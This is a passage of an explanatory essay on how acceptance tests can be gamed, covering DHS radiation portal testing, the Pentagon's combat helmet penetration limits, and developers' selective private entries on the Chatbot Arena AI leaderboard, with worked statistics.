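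DHS strongly disagreed with GAO. It pointed out that the report explained near the beginning why each test had so few runs, and argued that repeating the caveat throughout would have been tedious. It also said that leaving the Phase 3 data out of the decision would have invited accusations of "cherry-picking". That is a reasonable point, since a buyer should look at the relevant data it has. But GAO was willing for the Secretary to see the data along with its uncertainty. The problem was that DNDO had decided beforehand which results would count, then changed the rule after the tests were over. A tester who can do that has more chances to find support for a pass, even if every number is accurate.

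Phase 3 tested many cases a few times each, which is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses when time is limited. Repeating a few cases many times, as in Phase 1, gives more precise results but only for a narrow set of conditions, and the contractors had rehearsed on the Phase 1 materials. Phase 3 had too few repetitions to compare the machines precisely. Neither phase could reliably show how the portals would perform on a wide range of unfamiliar loads.

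### The improved tests of 2008

DNDO ran new tests in 2008, and GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) judged them much better. The plan gave the contractors no part in running the performance tests, and DNDO held no preliminary runs with the threat objects used in the formal tests. CBP officers operated the handheld detectors. They could not call the laboratory during the test, but DNDO counted a request for help as a correct outcome when the container held a potential threat. This assumed that the laboratory's scientists would always have reached the right answer, so any error in that assumption favoured the old equipment.

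Other parts of DHS also had more control. CBP made the final decision on how serious each fault was, and a portal with a critical or severe fault could not move to the next phase. DNDO and CBP kept to this rule even though it delayed the programme. The only portal to finish integration testing, which checked that the machines would work with the systems at a port, did so about four months late.

By then DHS had also defined a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". For primary screening, the new portals had to detect several kinds of threat at least as well as the plastic ones, detect highly enriched uranium better, and send at least 80 per cent fewer innocent loads to secondary screening. For secondary screening, they had to halve the chance of misidentifying nuclear material and reduce the average time to release an innocent truck.

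The results for certain shielded nuclear materials depended heavily on the amount of shielding. CBP set the alarm level of the plastic portals using the Energy Department's classified threat guidance, which was based on light shielding.

| Amount of shielding | New portals | Plastic portals |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly below the guidance | Often detected the material | Often detected the material |
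| About the level of the guidance | Did better than the plastic portals | Did worse than the new portals |
| Somewhat above the guidance | Had difficulty | Had difficulty |
| Moderate or heavy | Not tested | Not tested |

Comparing the old and new portals at the shielding level in the guidance favoured the new ones. Officials told GAO that they had based the guidance on what the old plastic portals could detect, without analysing how much shielding a smuggler could use. Detection becomes less likely as shielding thickens, and it can fall quickly once a detector is near its limit. A slightly more sensitive detector has its largest advantage in the narrow range where the old detector has begun to fail and the new one has not, and little advantage where both nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Because officials had set the guidance by the old portals' limits, DHS was asking for an improvement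 near the point where even a small gain in sensitivity would make a visible difference.

DHS answered that no test could cover every way of hiding nuclear material, and that its experts and the Energy Department's had chosen a range suited to this type of detector. DNDO had deliberately included cases where both systems always succeeded, cases where both always failed, and several in between. This was a large improvement on the 2007 testing because it showed where the portals stopped working. The test still covered shielding and masking only separately, so it could not show how the portals would perform if a smuggler used both.

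DHS and GAO also disagreed about the baseline. The plastic portals already used energy windowing, which compares the radiation in different energy bands, and CBP had repeatedly urged DNDO to find out how much more it could do. DHS replied that its experts believed most of the gain had already been achieved. GAO accepted that this might be true, but noted that DNDO had collected the data to check and had not yet paid for the analysis. Even a modest improvement in the old portals could matter, because the new ones were required to be only slightly better.

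### Failure at the ports

In January 2009, CBP began testing at working ports the one new portal that was ready. It suspended the test after about two weeks because the portal was sending more trucks to secondary screening than the plastic ones did. DNDO raised the alarm thresholds, and in a second test that summer the portal cut referrals by about 69 per cent, still short of 80 per cent.

GAO's November 2009 testimony, *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, described two more serious faults that the second attempt exposed. The portal raised too many false alarms for a type of nuclear material that rarely appears in legitimate cargo and that requires officers to take special precautions. It also shut down during testing without alerting the officer, who in normal service would have let unscanned cargo into the country.

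DNDO decided to fit a warning light and to make the portal less sensitive to the material that had caused the false alarms. It checked the new setting by running recorded data through the manufacturer's simulation tool. DNDO said the modified portal still outperformed the plastic ones, but the office had no plans to test it again on real nuclear material in Nevada. The 2008 results therefore came from a more sensitive machine than the one CBP would receive.

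DHS then dropped the new portals from primary screening and, in October and November 2010, tested them for secondary screening only. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) concluded that they had failed the field tests of both years, and that they sometimes did not turn on or keep working through a day of testing. In July 2011 DNDO's new director told Congress that the office would not seek certification. DHS had by then spent roughly $230 million over five years, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011). The Secretary cancelled the programme in October 2011.

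The field tests used real cargo and could not include hidden nuclear material, so they mostly revealed false alarms and unreliable equipment. They do not show how much the 2007 rehearsals had inflated the portals' scores. DNDO maintained in 2010 that the portals had performed very much as predicted in controlled tests and that the remaining problem was where to set the alarm thresholds for real cargo. But raising a threshold to let more granite through can also let more uranium through.

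### Rehearsing the procedure and rehearsing the answers

GAO criticised SBInet for skipping dry runs and DNDO for holding them, but the criticisms are consistent. Dry runs at SBInet would have let the testers find mistakes in the written steps in time to correct them. The dry runs DNDO held in Nevada also showed the contractors what their machines would have to recognise.

Much of the work in DNDO's dress rehearsals was harmless. The team needed to know what data to collect and where errors were likely, and it could have learned this using other radioactive sources and shielding. Testers may correct the procedure after such a rehearsal. But once a contractor has adjusted the machine to the items in the formal test, results on those items no longer show how it performs on new ones.

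Knowing the test in advance helps a supplier more when the test covers less of the requirement. If a workstation must lock after 15 minutes, a supplier who knows that the tester will wait 15 minutes and look at the screen can still pass only by building a workstation that locks. But a radiation portal must find many kinds of material in many kinds of cargo, and any test can try only a small sample of them. A supplier who knows the sample can prepare for those cases and neglect the rest.

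Suppose, for illustration, that a portal identifies 95 per cent of the kinds of loads its makers tuned it on and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If nine-tenths of the test loads are of the familiar kinds, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 92 per cent. If only a tenth of smuggled loads are, it will identify 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 of them, or about 64 per cent. Running each test 60 times instead of 15 would make the estimate of the test score more precise, but it would not reveal the lower rate for smuggled loads.

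The contractors had to set up their portals for some of the test materials, because few materials can be used to make a nuclear weapon and a portal that had never been set up to recognise plutonium would be useless. But plutonium comes in different isotopic mixtures. Sandia's special tests found that the portals' performance varied with the mixture, and Sandia recommended that later tests use other kinds of plutonium. The improved 2008 tests still used weapons-grade plutonium but not reactor-grade, so they did not check whether the portals performed differently on the two.

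People who build learned systems fit them to one set of examples, the training data, and often use another set to choose between versions. Their standard rule is to keep the test data apart until the end, because a system can learn the peculiarities of the examples it has seen and then do badly on new ones. Contamination of AI benchmarks breaks this rule, and the Nevada test had the same problem. The dry runs gave the contractors something close to training data, and the formal test then used almost all of the same materials.

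Keeping test items apart also becomes harder with each round of testing. Once engineers have studied a portal's failures on a set of loads and corrected the software, they need different loads to check whether the correction works more generally. DNDO could have partly solved this problem with what it called injection studies, in which a computer added the radiation signature of a threat to scans of real cargo. It had about 7,000 usable scans from a seaport, enough to create far more unfamiliar cases than anyone could drive through a portal in Nevada. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had warned that such studies were better for comparing software than for finding a portal's true limits, which required real material. DNDO eventually decided that it did not need the injection studies for certification and would use them later to help with deployment.

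## Combat helmets and the change from 0 failures in 20 shots to 17 in 240

After the portal tests were over, DNDO changed which results would count. The Pentagon changed its combat helmet test in advance, in a published document, by raising the number of failures a design could have and still pass. Whether this weakened the test depends on how good the helmets are.

The Army introduced the Advanced Combat Helmet in 2002. In the helmet's first article test, testers fix each sample to a dummy head packed with modelling clay and fire five 9-mm pistol bullets at it, one each at the front, back, crown, left side and right side. A shot counts as a penetration if it makes a hole through the shell or leaves a piece of the bullet or shell in the clay.

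The old test fired five shots at each of four large helmets: one at room temperature, one hot, one cold and one that had soaked in seawater. The design failed if any of the 20 shots penetrated.

In 2007 the Secretary of Defense put the Pentagon's independent test office in charge of policy for testing body armour and helmets. The office published a new helmet test in December 2010. It called for 240 shots at 48 helmets, with three helmets of each of four sizes in each of the four conditions. A design could pass with up to 17 penetrations.

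### The 90/90 standard

The test office arrived at 17 by applying the 90/90 standard, which it already used for body armour. Under this standard, the test must show with 90 per cent confidence that a helmet stops at least 90 per cent of shots. *A Review of Combat Helmet Acceptance Testing*, a set of slides about the dispute, explains that a design that lets through 10 per cent of shots must have at least a 90 per cent chance of failing the test, so the consumer's risk (the chance that such a design passes) is no more than 0.10.

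If a test allows no failures, a design with failure rate p survives n shots with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting p at 0.10 gives the number of shots the standard requires:

$$0.9^{n}\le 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.10}{\ln 0.90}=21.85$$

So 22 shots without a failure meet the standard. The Army's 20 narrowly missed it, with a consumer's risk of 0.122. For 240 shots, the office needed the highest failure limit that kept the risk within 0.10. The acceptance formula gives a risk of 0.076 for a limit of 17 and 0.116 for a limit of 18, so the limit had to be 17. That is only 7 per cent of 240, because a design with a 10 per cent failure rate can by chance fail on fewer than 10 per cent of the shots in a test.

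### Slaughter's letter and Gilmore's reply

Louise Slaughter, a member of Congress from New York, had been pressing the Pentagon about body armour since 2006. On 26 June 2012 she wrote to the Secretary of Defense that government employees and contractors had told her office about the 17 permitted penetrations. She called the new standard "an unacceptably high risk" and pointed out that the department had recalled 44,000 helmets in 2010. According to DVIDS, the American military's news service, an Army general had said that those helmets fell short of the standard but that there was no evidence they had harmed anyone. Slaughter also asked the Pentagon's Inspector General to investigate, and wrote of her concern that the new standard put contractors ahead of the troops' need for effective equipment.

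Michael Gilmore, the test office's director, replied on 13 July, and the National Research Council reprinted both letters. Gilmore said that the new test required the same level of protection as the old one, since the old plan also came very close to 90/90, and that it gave much better information. He argued that firing more shots reduced the risk of both accepting a substandard helmet and rejecting a good one. He was concerned about rejecting good helmets because the services wanted lighter ones for soldiers in Afghanistan, and a small test could fail a lighter design that met the standard. He said that manufacturers' profits were not the reason for his concern.

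His letter contained an error that was probably unhelpful. He wrote that about 17 penetrations would occur if testers fired 240 shots at helmets that exactly met the standard. Such helmets let through 10 per cent of shots, so they would average 24 penetrations. The test allows at most 17, and these helmets would usually exceed that.

Gilmore's claim about the two risks is correct if "substandard" means a penetration rate of 10 per cent or more. Slaughter had not proposed another rate, but her objection makes sense only if much lower rates are also unacceptable.

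### The two plans at other penetration rates

At a true penetration rate of 5 per cent, the acceptance formula gives the old plan's chance of passing a design, on the left, and the new plan's, on the right:

$$0.95^{20}=0.358 \qquad\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{17} C(240,i)\,0.05^{i}\,0.95^{240-i}=0.942$$

The same calculation at four rates gives:

| True penetration rate | Chance of passing, 0 in 20 | Chance of passing, 17 in 240 |
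|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.905 | above 0.999 |
| 3% | 0.544 | above 0.999 |
| 5% | 0.358 | 0.942 |
| 10% | 0.122 | 0.076 |

The National Research Council gives slightly higher figures for the 5 per cent row, 0.38 and 0.95, and finds that the two curves cross at about 9.2 per cent. The new test is easier to pass than the old one below that rate and harder above it. A design that lets through one shot in twenty had about a one in three chance of passing the old test and would almost always pass the new one.

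So Gilmore was right that the plans were nearly equivalent at 10 per cent, and Slaughter had reason to think that the new one was weaker. The 90/90 standard fixes only one point on the operating characteristic curve. Many plans pass through or near that point but behave quite differently elsewhere, so calling a test "90/90" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

### What manufacturers were already achieving

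Which part of the curve matters to a buyer depends on roughly how good the helmets on offer are. The National Research Council collected results from first article tests and production lots and found 7 penetrations in 12,174 shots, or about 0.06 per cent. (Its summary prints the total as 12,147, apparently by swapping two digits.) The committee used 0.5 per cent as a cautious figure, which is still only a twentieth of the 10 per cent rate at which the test office had chosen to control the government's risk.

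The National Research Council found no scientific link between the penetration rate in the test and injuries to soldiers' heads, and so no scientific basis for a limit of 10 per cent or any other figure. The test office seems to have chosen 10 per cent because its body armour rules used that figure and the old helmet test roughly satisfied it. But the Army had adapted the old test from earlier helmet protocols without designing it to meet any particular risk, so the match was more or less an accident.

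The old test also gave manufacturers a stronger incentive to keep penetration rates low. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through 20 shots without a penetration, a manufacturer needs a penetration rate of about 0.5 per cent. According to *A Review of Combat Helmet Acceptance Testing*, a rate of 5.5 per cent gives the same chance under the new plan. Manufacturers design helmets to pass the test while keeping them light and cheap enough to sell. If they can pass comfortably with helmets ten times as penetrable as their current ones, they have less reason to maintain quality. This was the committee's main objection to the new plan.

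A buyer would learn little about such a decline from a pass alone. Suppose the buyer is trying to tell a design with a 0.5 per cent failure rate from one with a 5 per cent rate. By Bayes' rule, a pass under the old plan multiplies the odds in favour of the better design by 0.905/0.358, or about 2.5, while a pass under the new plan multiplies them by about 1.06. A buyer who started with even odds would be about 72 per cent sure of having the better design after a pass under the old plan, and about 51 per cent sure after a pass under the new one.

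The incentive argument needs qualifying because manufacturers must also get each production lot accepted, and in 2012 the test office made the lot test much harder. The old test used only one or two helmets, which Gilmore called indefensible. For lots of more than 500 helmets, the new one required 65 shots with no more than one penetration. A manufacturer whose penetration rate rose to 5 per cent would easily pass the design test, but only about 16 per cent of its large lots would be accepted.

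The National Research Council considered this mismatch a fault, because a design test should normally be the harder of the two. A weak design would fail only after the factory had started making it. But the lot test would still have caught most bad lots, and it gave manufacturers a reason to stay well below 5 per cent.

### How the test office set the limit

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Advanced Combat Helmet Technical Assessment* (2013) judged the new test an improvement because it used a larger sample, but found that the office had not based the requirement on data about helmets. For body armour, the office had used a study of how the plates performed, but it said that no comparable data existed for helmets.

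Test officials wanted a common standard for all protective equipment. They told the inspectors that separate standards would be hard to manage and that the public might ask why one item had a lower standard than another. These concerns are understandable, but they don't show that the same standard suits both a chest plate and a helmet.

Before the new test came out, the Army programme office that manages the helmet filed nine formal objections to the first draft and warned that allowing any percentage of penetrations could have unintended consequences. The test office responded that "discussion will occur". The Department of Defense Inspector General found no evidence that a technical discussion took place or that the test office used the comments. During the investigation, the programme office said it now agreed with the 90/90 standard because the old test nearly met it. Nobody had asked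 the manufacturers for comments. They told the inspectors that they could perform well above the requirement.

### The case for firing 240 shots

The Army still had good reason to replace its 20-shot test, which used only large helmets. The National Research Council considers helmets of different sizes to be different products, because they have different shells, moulds and manufacturing settings. Shots at large helmets therefore provide little evidence about small ones.

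More shots also give a better estimate of the penetration rate, as long as somebody looks at the number of penetrations as well as whether the helmets passed. One penetration in 240 shots puts the rate below 1.6 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, according to the National Research Council, while ten put it below only about 6 per cent. Both results pass under the new plan, but a buyer who saw both counts would easily choose the helmets with one penetration. The old test did not allow this comparison, because helmets passed only with zero penetrations in 20 shots.

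The pass mark applied to the total from all sizes and conditions, so a design could pass with all 17 penetrations at room temperature and none when hot, cold or wet. In that example, which came from the Department of Defense Inspector General, the design would have failed 28 per cent of its 60 shots at room temperature. The test office promised to look for such clusters, order more testing where it found them, and not field a helmet that did badly. The inspectors pointed out that refusing a helmet that had officially passed could cause contractual problems.

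### Repairing the test

In 2012, with the test office's approval, the Army added a first stage. Testers fire 22 shots, and any penetration fails the design. If there are none, they fire the other 218 and allow up to 17 penetrations. To pass, a design must survive both stages, so its chance of passing is the product of the two probabilities. At a 5 per cent penetration rate:

$$0.95^{22}\times\sum_{i=0}^{17}C(218,i)\,0.05^{i}\,0.95^{218-i}=0.324\times0.974=0.315$$

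This is slightly stricter than the old test's 0.358. The first 22 shots decide almost every result, because a design with this failure rate that passes them will nearly always pass the rest. The remaining shots are useful mainly for comparing sizes and conditions.

The National Research Council approved of the two-stage plan as a short-term solution because it restored the incentive to keep penetrations rare. But the plan also brought back the weaknesses of a small test with no failures allowed. It rejects about one in ten designs with a penetration rate of 0.5 per cent, a cautious estimate of the current rate, and accepts almost a third of designs with a rate ten times higher.

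A better method is to choose two points on the curve before choosing the plan. The buyer picks a low failure rate that should have a high chance of passing and a higher rate that should have a low chance, then looks for a number of shots and a failure limit that satisfy both. For example, the National Research Council asked for at least a 90 per cent chance of passing at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent and at most a 10 per cent chance at 5 per cent. A plan of 77 shots with one penetration allowed meets both requirements.

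The test office later lowered the limit but kept the 240 shots. *Managing Risks* (Hester, Johnson and Freeman, 2015) describes the new test for aramid helmets, the type that includes the Advanced Combat Helmet. The test allows three penetrations overall, with no more than two in any one helmet size, and sets similar limits for each condition and each part of the helmet. The table below uses only the overall limit. The other limits make the test slightly harder to pass.

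| Plan | Chance of passing at 0.5% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 22, then 17 in 218 | 0.896 | 0.315 | 0.016 |
| 1 in 77 | 0.943 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| 3 in 240 | 0.967 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

With a limit of three failures, the 240-shot test rejects fewer good designs than the original 20-shot test and almost never accepts a design with a 5 per cent failure rate. Gilmore was right that more shots could reduce both risks, but with the limit set at 17, the extra shots served to protect against helmets far worse than anyone was making.

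### Was this gaming?

The change was gaming by the definition used for the other cases, at least for some designs. The new limit raised the chance of passing for any design with a penetration rate below about 9 per cent, without making the helmet stop more bullets. The change mostly prevented an undeserved failure for a design at the current level of quality, but it turned a probable failure into a probable pass for a design with a 5 per cent penetration rate.

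The evidence does not suggest that anyone changed the limit to get a bad helmet accepted. The test office had a good reason to fire more shots and used a recognised statistical rule to set the limit. Gilmore also asked the National Research Council to check the result. No known helmet needed the looser limit. The council had data on four helmets from tests of 96 or 240 shots, and none was penetrated in 816 shots altogether. At SBInet, by contrast, officials granted deviations for sensors and radar that had already fallen short.

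The argument about lighter helmets is stronger. The first contract to use the new test was to be for a version of the helmet weighing 8 per cent less. If Gilmore thought a lighter design might fail the old test unfairly, he was prepared to accept helmets that let through more bullets than the existing ones. This could be sensible, since a soldier who can move faster may be safer overall. But the Pentagon should have made that decision openly, by comparing the weight saved with the protection lost, before it wrote a failure limit that allowed for it. The National Research Council wanted such a study before the Pentagon accepted more penetrations, and noted that the existing helmet had undergone no design change that could justify them.

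A calculation can therefore be correct at the quality level its designers chose and still produce a looser threshold. Anyone relying on a pass mark, including the safety thresholds AI developers set for their own releases, needs to know the chance of passing at several levels of quality, especially the levels suppliers are likely to offer.

### What zero failures can show

A rule that permits no failures sounds as if it guarantees that failures are very rare. In fact it only limits how common they can plausibly be. Suppose a design survives n shots without a penetration. The highest failure rate consistent with this at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

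$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. So after zero failures in n independent trials, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

For 20 shots without a penetration, the rule gives 15 per cent (the exact figure is 13.9), and for 240 it gives 1.25 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a design matches the 0.5 per cent rate, testers would need about 600 shots without a penetration, or 120 helmets with five shots each. The Army had good evidence that its helmets were much better than that, but the evidence came from thousands of shots at many production lots.

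The same calculation shows that, of the two plans Slaughter and Gilmore argued about, the new one gives the stronger guarantee about the worst helmet that might pass. The worst passing score in the new test, 17 penetrations in 240 shots, puts the rate below about 10.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, while a perfect score in the old test puts it below 13.9 per cent. However, manufacturers had to make much better helmets to be confident of passing the old test.

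## Chatbot Arena and the choice among private entries

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. It started in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. Buyers use the ranking to compare models, and developers use it to help choose which version to publish. It can therefore serve as an acceptance test for both, although it sets no pass mark and nobody has to consult it before buying or releasing a model. A developer can game the ranking by entering several versions in private and publishing only the best result.

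### How votes become a ranking

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works on Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives two answers, labelled A and B, from models the site has picked. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

Beating a strong opponent should count for more than beating a weak one, and many pairs of models never meet. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also produces sports ratings. Each model i has a score Rᵢ, and the difference between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other:

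$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the time.

The best models are much closer together than that. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the 20th-placed model only 58 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. Neighbouring models were therefore about three points apart on average, so a small gain could move a model up several places. Those places are worth money, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat the ranking as a credible sign of quality.

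### 27 private entries before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the board. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its commercial rivals.

The Arena's published data leaves out votes on unreleased models, so between January and March 2025 the team collected about 5,800 random contests from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. On this evidence, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main board shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the board for images. Google had ten on the main board and the start-up Reka had one. The team found no private variants from academic labs.

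Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate. But the Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In its published reply to the paper, the Arena disputes many other figures but not the figure of 27.

### How much the best of N entries gains

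Suppose a developer enters N equally good variants, and chance gives each measured score an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The retry formula gave the chance of at least one pass in several attempts. A leaderboard rewards the highest score, so what matters here is the average size of the largest error:

$$E[\text{best observed score}-\text{true score}]=a_N\,s$$

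The multiplier a is 0.56 for two entries, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equally good variants therefore scores about 2s above its true level, and the best of 50 scores only another 0.25s higher.

On the Arena, s depends mainly on the number of votes. If a model meets equally strong opponents n times with no ties, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√n. One percentage point of win rate is worth about seven points of score, so s is roughly 347/√n, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. After 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical entries would gain about 22 points by luck, or about seven places if neighbouring models are three points apart. The gain would fall to about 13 points after 3,000 votes each.

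Now suppose the variants really differ, and their true scores have a standard deviation of t. The observed scores spread out more, and the best one stands further above the family's average. On average, part of that lead is real and the rest is luck:

$$\text{observed gain}=a_N\sqrt{s^2+t^2},\qquad \text{real share}=\frac{t^2}{s^2+t^2}$$

For 27 variants with 1,000 votes each (s = 11), the gains in points are:

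| Spread of true scores, t | Observed gain | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 5 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| 12 | 33 | 18 | 15 |
| 25 | 55 | 46 | 9 |

The more the variants differ, the more the developer gains by choosing among them, and the smaller the share of that gain that is due to luck. However, the part that isn't luck shows only that the Arena's visitors prefer the chosen variant, which may be no better at summarising a contract or fixing a program.

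The calculation assumes independent errors. On a benchmark with fixed questions, variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so choosing the highest scorer gains less. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar their errors are. On the Arena, each variant collects its own votes. When Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public Arena contests, they found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same provider, so the formula for independent errors should be close to correct there.

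A leaderboard selects for luck even when every developer enters only once, because the top entry tends to be one that scored above its true ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leading score of 79.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Developers add to this effect when they test several variants privately and enter the best, and outsiders can't correct for that without knowing how many variants each developer tried.

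### The dispute over the size of the gain

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average, though a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues had chosen to put into the simulation. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena reports that in its own simulation the best of 50 identical entries gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

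The formula gives about 14 points for the Arena's case, and slightly less if some votes are ties, so the Arena's figure is credible. But the formula applies only to identical entries. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, the observed scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 1,000 votes, most of that spread would come from true differences between variants, and about five-sixths of the gain would be real. The two simulations are therefore compatible. Choosing between them requires knowing how much a developer's private variants typically differ, and neither side has published that.

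LMArena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The arithmetic mostly supports the first claim once a model has several thousand votes. The second is reasonable if the developer wants to please people like the Arena's visitors. But a developer who can try 27 variants still has an advantage over an equally capable developer who can try only one.

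Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. The intervals imply an error of about 11 points for each score, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues were arguing that noise alone can move a model four places, and the Arena's objection supports this. The overlap would matter more if the Arena gave such models a tied rank, but Hays and colleagues noted in 2026 that it did not allow ties.

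The team then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real. These are only two comparisons, but they show that a developer choosing between two plausible versions could move up the leaderboard considerably.

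### Votes, prompts and removed models

Private entries also give developers data. A developer that connects its own models to the Arena sees every prompt visitors send them, while one whose models are hosted by another company can ask for only 20 per cent of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of contests its models took part in. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained settings anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent.

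LMArena replied that open models had a share of 40.9 per cent and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open, since the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6 per cent, close to the Arena's figure. Both totals are consistent with the finding that two companies received about two-fifths of the data.

The two sides also agree that the site showed some models more often than others. The paper found that one model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while Reka's highest share was 3.3 per cent. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. LMArena can adjust the scores for this uneven exposure, but the favoured developers still receive more prompts.

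To find out whether those prompts help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They tested each on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with another AI model judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
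|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent as a relative gain of 112 per cent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about the live Arena. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain. ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6 per cent with the Arena's across existing models, but this may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's answers to Arena-style prompts without improving its exam score. A test of ordinary office tasks would have been a better check than an exam, since chat data was unlikely to help much with multiple-choice questions.

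Developers can rehearse for the Arena to some extent, as the portal contractors did for Nevada, because some prompts repeat even though visitors keep writing new ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

The paper's criticism of how the Arena retires models is harder to assess. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had dropped 87.8 per cent of open-weight models and 89 per cent of open-source ones, against 80 per cent of proprietary ones. The difference is modest, and the models' age or quality may explain part of it.

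Removing models can distort the scores because visitors' prompts change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 per cent. A retired model keeps a score based on the old mixture, even if it would do better on the new one. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues showed that removing one model halfway through could change the order of the others. But the simulated models had very different strengths on the two kinds of task, so the simulation doesn't show how much removals affected the real ranking. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

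### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its launch text, copied on Simon Willison's blog, promoted a model called Maverick and gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. According to the press report on Singh and colleagues' paper, users were confused because they did not find Maverick better than models ranked below it.

The version on the Arena differed from the one Meta had released. Researchers found a note in Meta's documentation that the company had optimised the entry "for conversationality", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, which showed that it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports.

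The Arena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Meta's spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company often explores several variants and that this one was optimised for chat. The released version came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The older models that beat it included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News.

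Meta had disclosed the difference, but a reader who saw only the headline score could easily think the released Maverick had earned the other version's rank. More votes would not have corrected the result, because visitors preferred the version Meta had entered. The Arena had to test the released model to find out how good it was.

### Who could test in private

Singh and colleagues accused the Arena of having an unstated policy that let a few favoured companies test many model variants. LMArena said that it had published its policy on 1 March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

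The surviving text partly supports both sides. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* says that the site worked with open-source and commercial developers on "preview testing", so private testing was not a secret. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider could test multiple variants. A small lab reading the old policy might therefore not have known that it could ask for 27 places. The Arena's figures for Cohere are evidence against simple favouritism, though Cohere had entered some of those models to study private testing. To settle whether access was equal, the Arena would have to publish who asked for places and who got them.

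### The rules and the evidence in 2026

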